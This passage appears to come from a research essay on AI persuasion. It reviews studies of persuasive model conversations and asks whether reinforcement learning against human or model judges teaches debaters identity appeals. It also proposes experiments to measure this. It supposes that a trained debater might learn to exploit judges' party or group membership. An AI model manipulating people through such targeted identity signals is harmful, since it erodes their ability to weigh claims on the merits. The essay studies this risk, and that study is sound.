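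In a separate analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on conditions such as the model, prompt, personalization and training method. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and contained 22.5 claims, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 5 of the additional 6.5 points. The method mostly selected for information, although none of the strategies it could choose from centered on the participant's party or religion.

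### What training on verdicts could teach

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, can increase a tactic's frequency more than choosing among candidate responses can. Each round of training starts from the habits that the previous round strengthened. A tactic that doubled in frequency every round would go from one response in 1,000 to nearly every response in ten rounds.

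*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind in which a small Llama model learned to persuade a larger one. Training made it much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to two models from other developers, though the trained model was still less persuasive than the leading models. It learned principles predicted by Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how a speaker can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. This is some evidence that optimizing for persuasion leads models to rely on information, but the listeners were all models, which don't belong to a party or church, so in-group signals might have had no effect on them.

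The choice of reward also affects what a model learns. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an earlier system whose reward combined persuasion with emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. A model trained this way might adopt a warm manner because warmth raises its reward, whether or not warmth persuades anyone. To find out what a model learns from being rewarded for persuasion alone, researchers would have to base the reward only on the change in opinion or, in a debate, the verdict.

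A model trained on human verdicts would learn small tactics slowly. In the earlier illustration of judges' leanings, a one-point signal changes about 2% of verdicts, so a debater that uses it against an equal opponent wins 52% of the time instead of 50%. It takes about 20,000 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Reinforcement learning doesn't require statistical significance, but the other reasons debaters win could easily obscure such a small advantage. Ten extra claims, at 0.3 points each, would change about 6% of verdicts, so the model would probably learn the value of information first.

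Under a word limit, once both debaters fill their speeches with the best claims they can find, they can add another only by removing one that is nearly as good. Changing how they present their claims may then be the easiest way left to improve. Identity appeals could therefore be rare early in training and common later, and a short training run would not show the increase.

Whether a debater learns to use identity signals also depends on who the judges are. If they all come from one country or profession, the debater can learn a signal that works on the whole pool without knowing anything about an individual judge. In a politically mixed pool, a signal that wins verdicts from one party's judges may lose as many from the other's, in which case training would not reinforce it. If the debater were told each judge's party, it could use the signal only where it helps, and training would reinforce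 that.

Model judges make it cheap to run enough debates to detect a small effect, but a debater trained against them learns what persuades models. If model judges favour speakers who resemble their personas, as Roy's simulations suggest, the debater might learn identity appeals that real people find clumsy. It might also miss appeals that work only on people.

Training debaters to win isn't necessarily harmful. Khan and colleagues found that judges reached more truthful answers when the debating models were more persuasive, but they tested this on reading comprehension questions, and the result may not hold for questions about vaccines or taxes.

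### Results that would confirm or refute growth

The most direct test would compare an older and a newer model, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.4. Each would write messages with and without an in-group signal, using the same facts. If $g$ is the number of points the signal adds, the quantity of interest is

$$g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}.$$

Judging by the precision of the *Levers* experiments, a study would need about 32,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and about 8,000 for a two-point difference.

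The researchers would also have to ask readers which side the author was on. If the share who answer correctly rises well above 46% and the signal adds more points, better imitation has probably made the signal more powerful. If nearly all readers recognize the author's side in the newer model's writing and the signal still adds almost nothing, the main argument that identity appeals will gain power fails. If recognition stays the same but the effect grows, newer models must be using group membership more effectively in some way other than making it clearer.

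Such a test should include the newest models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the current leading models, but neither was in the *Levers* experiments, the role-play experiment or the expert comparison. They could affect opinion differently from earlier models, and they could also use identity differently when not told to rely on information.

A separate experiment could test whether training encourages identity appeals. Researchers could train two copies of a debater on human verdicts, giving only one of them the judges' political affiliations, and count the identity appeals in each copy's speeches as training progresses. They could then show new judges the final debates with those appeals intact or replaced by neutral sentences of the same length. If the appeals become more common during training, comparing the verdicts on the two versions would show whether the debater has learned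 a tactic that helps it win or a habit that makes no difference.
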